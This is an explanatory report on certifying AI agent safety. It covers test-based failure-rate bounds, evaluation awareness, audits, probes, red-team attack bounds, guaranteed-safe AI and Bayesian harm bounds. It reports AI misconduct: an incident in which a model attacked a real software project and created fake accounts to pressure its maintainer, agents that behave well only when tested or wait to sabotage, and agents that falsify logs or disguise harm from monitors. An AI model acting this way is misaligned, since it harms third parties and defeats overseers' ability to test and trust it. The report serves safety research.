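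Suppose the company certifies the coding agent itself, and finds that at most 0.1% of its actions are harmful. The agent takes a million actions a month, and ten of them change the security settings of the company's servers. If harmful actions occurred at random at the certified rate, they would affect the security settings about once every eight years. But an agent that sabotages all ten every month and does nothing else wrong has a failure rate of 0.001%, a hundredth of the certified limit. A random sample of 3,000 actions has a 97% chance of containing none of the ten.

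The certificate's bound holds for any set of failures, including one that an adversary chose, and this agent does not violate it. The company makes a mistake in the next step of the safety case if it estimates the harm by multiplying the number of failures by the harm of a typical one.

An agent that recognizes tests can make the bound itself false for real use. Suppose that it misbehaves whenever it believes that a situation is real. It believes this in a share a of real situations and a share b of tests. Its failure rate is then b in tests and a in use, and it passes n tests in a row with probability

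(1 − b)^n.

This probability does not depend on a, so more tests of the same kind provide more evidence about b but none about a. An agent that recognized every test could pass any number of them and still misbehave at every real opportunity.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved a general version. Suppose that some condition occurs with probability ε in tests and δ in use, and raises the expected loss by L. For any way of estimating the risk in use from m random tests, there is a model, either safe or unsafe, for which the estimate is wrong on average by at least

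(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

If the condition occurs in one in 100,000 tests and 10% of real sessions, and always causes a failure, the average error after 3,000 tests is at least 2.4 percentage points. The tester has a 97% chance of never encountering the condition in those tests, and without encountering it can't tell the safe model from the unsafe one.

### Can models recognize tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each came from. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript looks more like a test to the model than a random real one does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and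 within each family of closed models, the newest one tested scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall and has since had several successors.

A model that distinguishes tests from real use imperfectly can still defeat a certificate if it misbehaves only in the cases it scores as most likely to be real. Suppose its scores for tests and for real use follow normal distributions with equal spread. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could misbehave only above a score that one test in 10,000 and 2.4% of real cases exceed. It would then have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, which would certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Its failure rate in real use would be 24 times that limit. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would be about three times the limit. Actual scores may not follow these distributions, especially at the extremes.

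Models also represent the difference between test prompts and real ones internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on activations separated the two in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

The evidence on whether models act on this knowledge is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two less worrying results. In one, models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In the other, the compliance gap, which is the difference in how a model responds to requests in the two contexts, exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. A gap of less than 1% is reassuring for a company that wants to certify a failure rate of 10%,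 but it could still push the rate above a limit of 0.1%.

### AISI's study of its July incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

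AISI published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
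|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

If the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, the absence of failures would certify a failure rate of at most 1%. Treating the 100 scenarios as the independent tests instead gives a bound of 3%. But the newer Claude models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing tests.

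GPT-5.5's clean record may not hold where attacking is easier. When it did not go through with an attack, the main explanation in its reasoning was a practical obstacle.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it thought the consequences were real. But models can also mistake real situations for simulations. In July, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was attacking as "personas". OpenAI has reported such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a model that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation would misbehave more than seven times as often as a 0.1% limit allows. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior in tests as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. Good behavior deserves less weight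 when the model suspects a test.

Testers cannot establish how the model will behave by asking it. When the researchers replayed the incident with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

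A clean record in such tests also doesn't rule out models that wait for a better opportunity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when four earlier models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. AISI warns that its method might miss sabotage by sophisticated models, which might attempt it only when they are confident of success.

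### Auditing real traffic

A company can avoid artificial tests by grading what the agent did in real use. It has to choose which actions to grade randomly and secretly, and the safest time to choose is after the agent has acted. The company could toss a weighted coin for each completed action and send the selected ones to experts. The agent cannot behave differently on the actions that will be graded, because nobody has chosen them when it acts.

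This makes the audited actions a random sample of everything the agent did that month, whatever its strategy. The bound no longer requires i.i.d. inputs or a fixed distribution, and it holds even if attackers wrote some of the inputs. If experts check 3,000 of a million actions and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of that month's actions were harmful.

Replaying old traffic in a test environment does not have this advantage, because the agent might recognize the replay. Simulated tool results can look artificial, and conversations originally held with another model carry traces of that model. Li and colleagues found that whether other models took a transcript for a test depended partly on which model had written it, even after its last several messages had been regenerated.

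Audits of live actions can still miss rare, deliberate failures. An audit of 3,000 actions would very probably miss all ten sabotaged ones in the earlier example. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would have to audit about 259,000 of the million. If it knows which actions are critical, it can check all of them and sample the rest, but this only protects against dangers the company has thought of.

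The audit also covers only the past. An agent that behaves well for a year and then sabotages the servers on a day it chooses will pass every audit before that day. To extend the bound to next month, the company has to assume that the agent is not waiting for an opportunity, which is part of what the company wanted to show. The damage may also be done before an expert sees the harmful action, so this approach suits low-stakes settings best.

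Auditors must also recognize harm when they see it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions because the model's faulty reasoning made them look justified. If auditors miss half of the harmful actions, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a limit no lower than 0.2%. If the agent can disguise all of them, the sample supports no limit.

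Searching the logs for signs of trouble finds rare incidents much faster than random sampling. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. A random audit would have needed about 254 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. But a search doesn't bound the number of incidents it missed. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that contained one of the incidents.

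### Evidence from model internals

A model's internal activations could show whether it responded to a test as if it were real. The company could train a probe, a classifier that reads the activations, and compare its readings in tests with those in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, based on how often the language model Beam says that it is being tested. Beam says so about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in jailbreak tests, where it says so more often. This is useful evidence that the tests are realistic, but a model may recognize a test without saying so, and Li and colleagues describe spoken awareness as a lower bound on awareness.

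Researchers can also suppress the agent's internal signal that it is being tested and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behavior. If the agent still behaves well, awareness of the test is less likely to be the reason why. But the company deploys the unaltered agent, so a certificate for the altered one does not automatically apply. The intervention may also leave the agent other ways of recognizing the test.

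Probes can also help to estimate how often a dangerous condition occurs in use, but the estimates take a lot of data. Srivastava defines a probe's quality γ as the share of dangerous cases it flags plus the share of harmless cases it passes, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within ε_R with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

m = 18 / (γ² ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

samples from real use and as many from tests. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, γ is 0.8. An estimate accurate to one percentage point, at 95% confidence, then takes about 1.5 million samples of each kind. For a tenth of a point it takes about 154 million.

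The formula also requires the probe's accuracy. To measure it, the company needs examples of the hidden behavior, which an agent that conceals its behavior well will not supply. Detection also has theoretical limits. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied defenses against an attacker who changes a function's behavior on a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that an efficient defense exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, but that none exists for general circuits of realistic size under a cryptographic assumption. Real models may be easier to inspect than the worst circuits, but a company would need evidence of that.

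### Testing against generated attacks

The company can also test against a program that generates attacks. Since each attempt may build on earlier ones, the company has to count whole campaigns, just as it counts whole sessions. A campaign might be 1,000 attempts against a fresh copy of the system. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, the company can claim with 95% confidence that this program, given 1,000 attempts per campaign, succeeds in at most 5% of campaigns.

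That restores a valid bound for one attacker, but the bound does not extend to a stronger one, and the results of Nasr and colleagues show how large the difference between attackers can be. Generated attacks may also look artificial, and a model that recognizes them may behave unusually well. AISI considers it a key next step to develop methods that search hard for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

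For a fixed list of attacks, the company can also account for an attacker who picks the best one for each request. It draws harmful requests at random, tries 1,000 attacks on each, and counts a request as a failure if any of them works. If 299 requests produce no failures, then, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of such requests withstand the entire list, provided that the model always responds the same way to the same prompt. This takes 299,000 runs. A longer list requires more runs but no more requests. However, a realistic list is far too long to try, since a vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10^60 different sequences of 20 words.

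UK AISI asks in its learning-theory agenda whether a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on "remaining jailbreak probability" is possible, and lists this among the open problems for which it was not aware of prior work. Lamb and colleagues' compression bounds on the jailbreak attempts in Egida partly answer the question. But these bounds concern a judge's verdicts on attacks from a fixed source, and they count false alarms as well as misses.

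Bounding an attacker's chance of success first requires defining that probability. If it means the success rate of new attacks from the same source as the training attacks, the existing theory applies. A model with a short description can't have memorized much about particular attacks, so its resistance to the training attacks should carry over to others like them. If attackers study the finished model before choosing their attacks, there is no fixed distribution to average over, and a short description does not limit where the remaining failures are. The company then needs either a proof that covers every input in some class or a way to limit the damage a failure can do. UK AISI also lists the second option as a research problem, asking how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases.

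## How do guaranteed-safe AI proposals handle these assumptions?

Guaranteed-safe AI proposals derive their guarantees from a mathematical model of the world instead of a sample of inputs. A proof about such a model can cover every input, including those an attacker chooses, without assuming that the future will resemble the past. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right about everything that matters for safety. Engineers can come close to such a model for software with a narrow task. For a general-purpose agent, much of the model would have to be learned from data, which would reintroduce statistical error.

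### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
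- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the model.

For the coding agent, the specification might say that no customer record may disappear without a backup. The world model would describe what commands do to files, databases and permissions. The verifier would examine each command the agent proposes, and the company would run only those that come with a proof. The agent can remain a black box because the guarantee covers its outputs. The company does not have to trust whatever found the proof either. Finding a proof can be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check it. An outside reviewer can run that program too.

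Such a guarantee has the form

Pr_M[ specification violated ] ≤ ε for every world model M in a set 𝓜,

where 𝓜 contains the models that the company considers possible. The guarantee does not cover worlds outside 𝓜. If the probability that the real world lies outside is at most η, the total risk is at most ε + η. A flawless proof with ε = 0 therefore supports a claim of only 1% if the company has a 1% doubt about its models.

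Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. World models run from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A held-out certificate is at level 0, since its only description of the world is the sample. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary tests at levels 1 to 3 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's behavior the search has not yet covered.

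### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support a numerical bound on a system's failure rate. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. ("Probably" means about 63% confidence here. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million miles.) But the conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

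Guaranteed-safe AI proposals object that every inference from test results to deployment assumes that the test inputs resemble those in deployment and that the system cannot tell the two apart. Powerful AI will create new situations, so developers should assume distribution shift will happen. Testers also miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

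The paper suggests one role for generalization theory, which is that a rigorous account of how deep networks generalize might let developers extrapolate from tests on a limited domain to a broader one. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds apply only within one distribution, and the total variation bound covers a second distribution only by allowing for the judge to fail on everything new. A better theory would have to establish what the network has learned, for instance that it applies the same rule to cloud-server commands as to file commands.

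### What replaces each assumption

A certificate treats the mix of future actions as fixed, but a world model describes how that mix arises and can include changes in it. The model includes ordinary probabilities, such as the chance that a disk fails during a backup. The company can also represent Bayesian uncertainty by spreading probability over several candidate models, according to how well each fits the data.

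For other quantities, such as what a user will type next, nobody has a defensible probability. The model can then list the possibilities without assigning probabilities to them, and the guarantee has to hold for each one. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and readable.

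Proving a property for every input also removes the assumption that nobody chooses inputs adaptively. A proof that covers every command a user could type holds whether the commands arrive at random or come from someone who has studied the system for months. No such proof exists for the judge that misses a harmful command only when 14 features are set a particular way, and a verifier that searches exhaustively will find the counterexample.

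When an action's effects are unknown, the model should over-approximate them by allowing everything that the real system might do, and usually more. Suppose the agent wants to run a script that is too complicated to analyze. A conservative model assumes that the script may change any file it has permission to change. If those permissions exclude the customer database, the company has proved that the script cannot change it, without having to understand the script. The verifier has to reject a script that does have permission to change the database, even though the script may be harmless. An over-approximate model therefore errs on the side of safety but blocks some harmless work.

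### A Bayesian bound on the risk of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what a verifier could guarantee when the correct world model is unknown. They assume that one of several candidate theories of the world is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions of harm can mislead, because the correct theory's prediction may be in the minority. Using the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. Their bounds on the risk of harm therefore account for how plausible each theory is.

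Each theory i starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories under which the observation was likely and lowers the weights of the others. Let w_i be the current weight of theory i, called the posterior, and h_i(x) the probability of harm that theory i predicts for action x. An asterisk marks the true theory.

If the observations are i.i.d., the true theory eventually outweighs every other one, provided that its prior weight was not zero. The verifier then looks for the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Call its weight w′ and its predicted harm h′. Since the true theory has the largest weight and this one has the largest product,

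w\* h′ ≥ w′ h′ ≥ w\* h\*,

and so h′ ≥ h\*. The cautious theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, for any action. But the theorem does not tell the company how many observations it needs, so the company cannot tell whether it has reached the point where the bound holds.

A second result drops the i.i.d. assumption. Each theory is now a distribution over whole sequences of observations, so it can describe drifting traffic, attackers who learn, or agents that copy one another. The true theory may never come out on top, but its weight is unlikely to collapse. Let π be its prior weight, p\*(D) the probability it gives to the data D, and m(D) the average of that probability over all theories, weighted by their priors. Bayes' rule says

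w\* = π · p\*(D) / m(D).

The weight falls below δπ only for data sets D with p\*(D) < δ · m(D). The total true probability of these data sets is less than δ times the sum of their m(D) values, and those values sum to at most 1. So at any given moment, the probability that the weight is below δπ is at most δ.

Jean Ville's 1939 inequality extends this to all moments at once. When the data come from the true theory, 1/w\* is positive and does not grow on average, so it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The betting monitors for distribution shift use the same inequality when they raise an alarm at 20 dollars.

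The harm bound now takes one line. The product w\* h\* is at most the largest such product over all theories, and w\* is at least δπ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

h\*(x) ≤ max_i w_i h_i(x) / (δπ)

for every action and at all times. An attacker may therefore choose the action after studying everything that has happened so far. The company also spends its error budget δ only once, whereas a new certificate every month needs a share of the budget each time.

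Dividing by δπ loosens the bound by a factor of 100,000 when δ = 0.01 and the prior weight π is 0.001. Certifying that the risk of harm is at most 1% then requires the product of weight and predicted harm to be at most one in ten million for every theory. If a theory with nearly all the weight predicts a 0.01% risk, the formula gives a bound of about 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

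Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version. The verifier ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δπ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory stays on this list at all times. The highest prediction of harm from any theory on the list is then a valid bound without any multiplication by 100,000.

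In an invented example, the coding agent wants to delete old log files, and the verifier uses an α just below 1 in 100,000:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted harm | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads the old logs | about 99% | 0.01% | Yes |
| A billing job reads them | 1% | 50% | Yes |
| An auditor will need them | 0.002% | 100% | Yes |
| The backup system depends on them | 0.0001% | 100% | No |

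The weighted average of the predictions is about 0.5%, so a verifier that used this average would allow the deletion under a 1% limit. The bound is 100% because of a theory with a weight of 2 in 100,000.

More data could settle the matter if the two theories predict different observations. Each observation that is half as likely under the billing theory as under the leading one halves the billing theory's relative weight, and ten of them remove it from the list. But if the billing job runs only in January, no observation before then distinguishes the two theories. Similarly, a theory that an agent will behave well only until a chosen date keeps its weight relative to a theory that the agent is harmless, however long the clean record before that date. Every clean test would improve a held-out certificate, but the Bayesian bound would not improve if the suspicious theory had enough prior weight.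 The verifier would then keep blocking an agent that may be harmless.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories, each with a prior weight of about 0.001. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so an agent that pursues high rewards also risks an explosion. A game lasts at most 25 rounds.

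A guardrail blocks any choice whose estimated risk is above a set limit. With α near zero, the guardrail based on the stronger bound blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that simply averages over the theories. The theorem gives 99% confidence only if α is below about 1 in 100,000, and it guarantees nothing if α is above about 1 in 1,000.

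The bound applies to one action at a time, so a company has to set the limit based on the risk over the whole session. When the limit was 10% per choice, many games ended in explosions even with a guardrail that used the true theory. A 10% risk taken 25 times leads to an explosion 93% of the time.

### What the bound still assumes

The true theory must be among those considered, and the company needs a lower limit on that theory's prior weight to choose α. This limit is easy to find for slot machines with 1,024 possible settings, but nobody knows how much weight the true theory of a coding agent's environment received. The company could weight theories by description length, as compression bounds do. An 80-bit theory would then have a weight of 2^(−80), and with δ = 0.01 the multiplier in the weaker bound would be about 10^26. If each observation halved a rival theory's weight relative to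 the true one, 87 observations would be enough to offset that multiplier. But only observations to which the two theories assign different probabilities change their relative weight, and a theory of a company's servers, users and attackers would be far longer than 80 bits.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the result, identifies two conditions that limit it: the true theory must be on the list, and the list must be countable. If a theory contains a quantity that can take any real value, such as an exact rate of attack, a smooth prior gives each value a weight of zero, and the bound would divide by zero. Rounding the values makes the list countable, but then the truth probably lies between two entries. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong when the truth is missing with a fair coin and two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands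 heads 40% of the time. However long the experiment runs, the weight keeps swinging from almost entirely on one theory to almost entirely on the other. With i.i.d. data, the weight generally concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but the closest theory may still underestimate the harm of a particular action.

The company must also compute each theory's weight. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for rich sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks that approximate it. They list the errors of these networks as an open problem and ask how to ensure the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

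Finally, the theories must predict the right kind of harm. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when the logs record harm. As long as the logs are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent then finds a way to falsify the logs, the observations start to favor the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories will probably remain candidates until the first time this happens. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, a cautious system could avoid that first instance of tampering. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a summary of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 experts, separates verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification meets people's needs. A proof or a Bayesian bound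 belongs to verification, so it can hold even if the specification defines harm wrongly, which is a failure of validation.

### When the world model is learned from data

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect systems that interact with users or the economy to need models that are at least partly learned. They warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts physics simulators, whose conditions of validity can be stated, with learned simulators, which depend on their data and on how well they generalize.

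Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For that probability to be 99% over a 200-step coding session, the model can be wrong on no more than one step in 20,000. The company could try to show this by testing the model's predictions on held-out data, which would take about 60,000 steps without an error. All the conditions on held-out tests would then apply to the world model instead of the judge.

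Even without any bad intent, a planner violates one of those conditions almost by design, because it uses the world model adaptively. It compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, and Wang and colleagues note that this favors actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose the model wrongly predicts an excellent result for one random plan in a thousand. If the agent considers 1,000 independent plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such an error, and the agent will tend to choose it. A certificate for the model's error rate on random plans would still be true, yet most of the agent's choices could rest on an error.

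Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, finds the same weakness in existing estimates of model error, which often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has already explored every state. Neither assumption holds once the agent changes its behavior. His example is a delivery robot that learned to navigate in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, because it was never there when forklifts were passing. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat such a route as uncertified until the robot has gathered data about it. An existing method called safe policy improvement is a step toward this. It keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if the policy is no worse than the old one in all of them. So far, it needs a lot of data and works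 mainly in small environments.

### Objections to formal verification

Andrew Dickson set out the critics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof applies to the physical world only through a model and measurements that nobody can prove correct. He also argues that the dangers people worry about most involve biology, minds and societies, for which no sufficiently exact model exists. Finally, a certificate for a physical machine cannot be checked remotely, as a mathematical proof can, because someone has to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the certificate.

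The problem appears in one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, a proposed AI system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Engineers might well prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, but they would need knowledge of human biology to tell whether the list contains every dangerous sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells. They also mention formally verified systems that attackers defeated through the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were correct, but the world model had left out something that the attackers could use.

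Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex in three ways:

1. **Uncertainty in the model.** A world model can include doubt about itself, and the guarantee becomes correspondingly weaker. This is sound for doubts that someone has thought of. Interference between neighboring memory cells is a hazard only in a model that includes it.
2. **Dangerous AI needs accurate models too.** If an AI system can carry out a complicated plan to take control, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs one plan that works, while a defender's model has to cover all of them, and accidents need no plan at all.
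3. **Every approach makes assumptions.** A world model only makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. This is the best of the three replies, although the assumptions differ in size. A random audit of last month's actions needs experts who recognize harm when they see it, but no theory of how harm comes about.

The objections are weakest where the model is nearly exact, as it is for much software. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system rather than its AI components. The coding-agent company probably can't prove that its judge recognizes every harmful command, since nobody can define "harmful" exactly. But it may be able to prove that no command from the agent's environment can reach the customer database. That claim is narrower, but it holds for all inputs and does not depend on how good the judge is or what the agent is trying to do.

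### Safeguarded AI and LawZero in 2026

Two organizations lead the attempt to build such systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the Safeguarded AI program with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. When the program began in 2024, it was meant to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks each output before it takes effect.

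The plan has since changed. Dalrymple, who then led the program, stopped a funding round for specialized machine-learning teams shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The program ends in late 2027.

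Ammann's evidence that verification works in practice comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research program. Its formally verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. The effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with system size, but she expects AI to change that. As proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will need to audit closely. As of November 2025, ARIA's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The firewall would protect people from AI-assisted attacks, but it would not certify an AI model's behavior.

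LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, works on the Bayesian side. Yoshua Bengio founded it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany will contribute up to $300 million more, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal, describes a world model that generates theories and a second component that uses them to answer questions. One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents, as the judge is for the coding agent.

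LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the central component, the Predictor. The Predictor learns to approximate Bayesian posterior probabilities from statements that come with information about their source, so that it can distinguish what someone wrote from what is true. The paper argues that a system trained this way can predict agents and the consequences of their actions without pursuing goals of its own. If that is right, it removes one worry about AI judges, that they might choose where to fail. The argument is for a predictor trained toward the true posterior, so a safety case would still need evidence of how closely the trained network approximates that posterior. The paper also acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

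*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor can estimate what would happen, but the system also needs independent verification and operational controls. The published experiment on the harm bounds is still the one with ten slot machines, where the computer could list all 1,024 theories and the true one was certain to be among them.

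## Which safety-case claims can an average error rate support?

An average error rate directly supports a claim that a component errs at most a certain share of the time on a stated mix of inputs. A claim about safeguards also needs evidence specific to harmful inputs. The rate is weak evidence of what a model cannot do and even weaker evidence of what it is trying to do. It can support a claim that a whole deployment is safe only if it would take many errors to cause serious harm and the company can correct the system before that many occur.

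### Four kinds of claim

The table starts with the claim that a certificate fits best.

| Claim | What a certificate would show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Component error:** the judge errs on at most 1% of actions | The claim itself, for the sampled mix | Evidence that the labels are right and the mix in use is the same |
| **Safeguards:** the safeguards stop harmful actions | The judge's miss rate, if the sample contains enough harmful actions | Evidence about the other safeguards and about attackers who search for misses |
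| **Inability:** the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack | How often it succeeds at sampled tasks with one set of tools | Evidence that better tools, more attempts or more effort would not change the result |
| **Aims:** the model will not sabotage its developer | How often it misbehaves in situations like the sampled ones | Evidence of how it would act where sabotage would succeed |

### Overall error and the miss rate

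A judge can err in two ways, and its overall error rate R combines them. If a share h of all actions is harmful, and the judge misses a share m of the harmful actions and blocks a share a of the harmless ones, then

R = h · m + (1 − h) · a.

For the judge that approves everything, m = 100% and a = 0, so its error rate is h, or 0.1% if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The company can conclude only that m ≤ R/h from a bound on R alone. With h = 0.1%, certifying that R ≤ 1% gives no information about m, and certifying that R ≤ 0.01% shows that m ≤ 10%. The company also has to establish h, because the limit on m doubles if harmful actions are half as common as it assumes.

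Using the overall error rate to bound the share of harmful actions the judge misses also wastes labels. Certifying an overall error rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 random actions without an error, and only about 30 of those are harmful. Testing the judge on those 30 alone would give about the same 10% bound.

Lamb and colleagues certified overall error and Brier scores, not miss rates. If half of all responses are harmful, a judge could meet even their best certified error bound on BeaverTails, 16.9%, and still miss about a third of the harmful responses. The same theorem can certify a miss rate if it is applied only to the harmful examples in a random sample, because these are themselves a random sample of harmful cases. But for an 80-bit adapter, certifying a 1% miss rate would take about 7,050 harmful examples without a miss, far more than a held-out test needs.

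Representative harmful examples are hard to find, and random audits supply them slowly. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, can write hundreds of harmful examples in a week, but these measure the miss rate only for that team's attacks. Incident records can be the most misleading source, because they contain only what somebody noticed. If staff find most incidents by reviewing what the judge blocked, the records will contain almost no misses, and the judge will look nearly perfect however much it lets through.

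The overall error rate can support a claim about how many harmful actions get through. On average, this number is at most the certified rate R times the total number of actions, so a judge certified at 0.01% lets through an average of at most 100 harmful actions per million actions. This limit may no longer hold if the agent starts to misbehave more often. A limit on the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the judge fails to catch, still holds in that case if the harmful actions are of the same kinds and in the same proportions as before.

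### What the model can do and what it is trying to do

Developers use inability claims to argue that a model would not be dangerous even without safeguards. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a published template for such an argument about cyberattacks. Part of the template's evidence is that the model scored no higher than a set baseline on a collection of hacking tasks.

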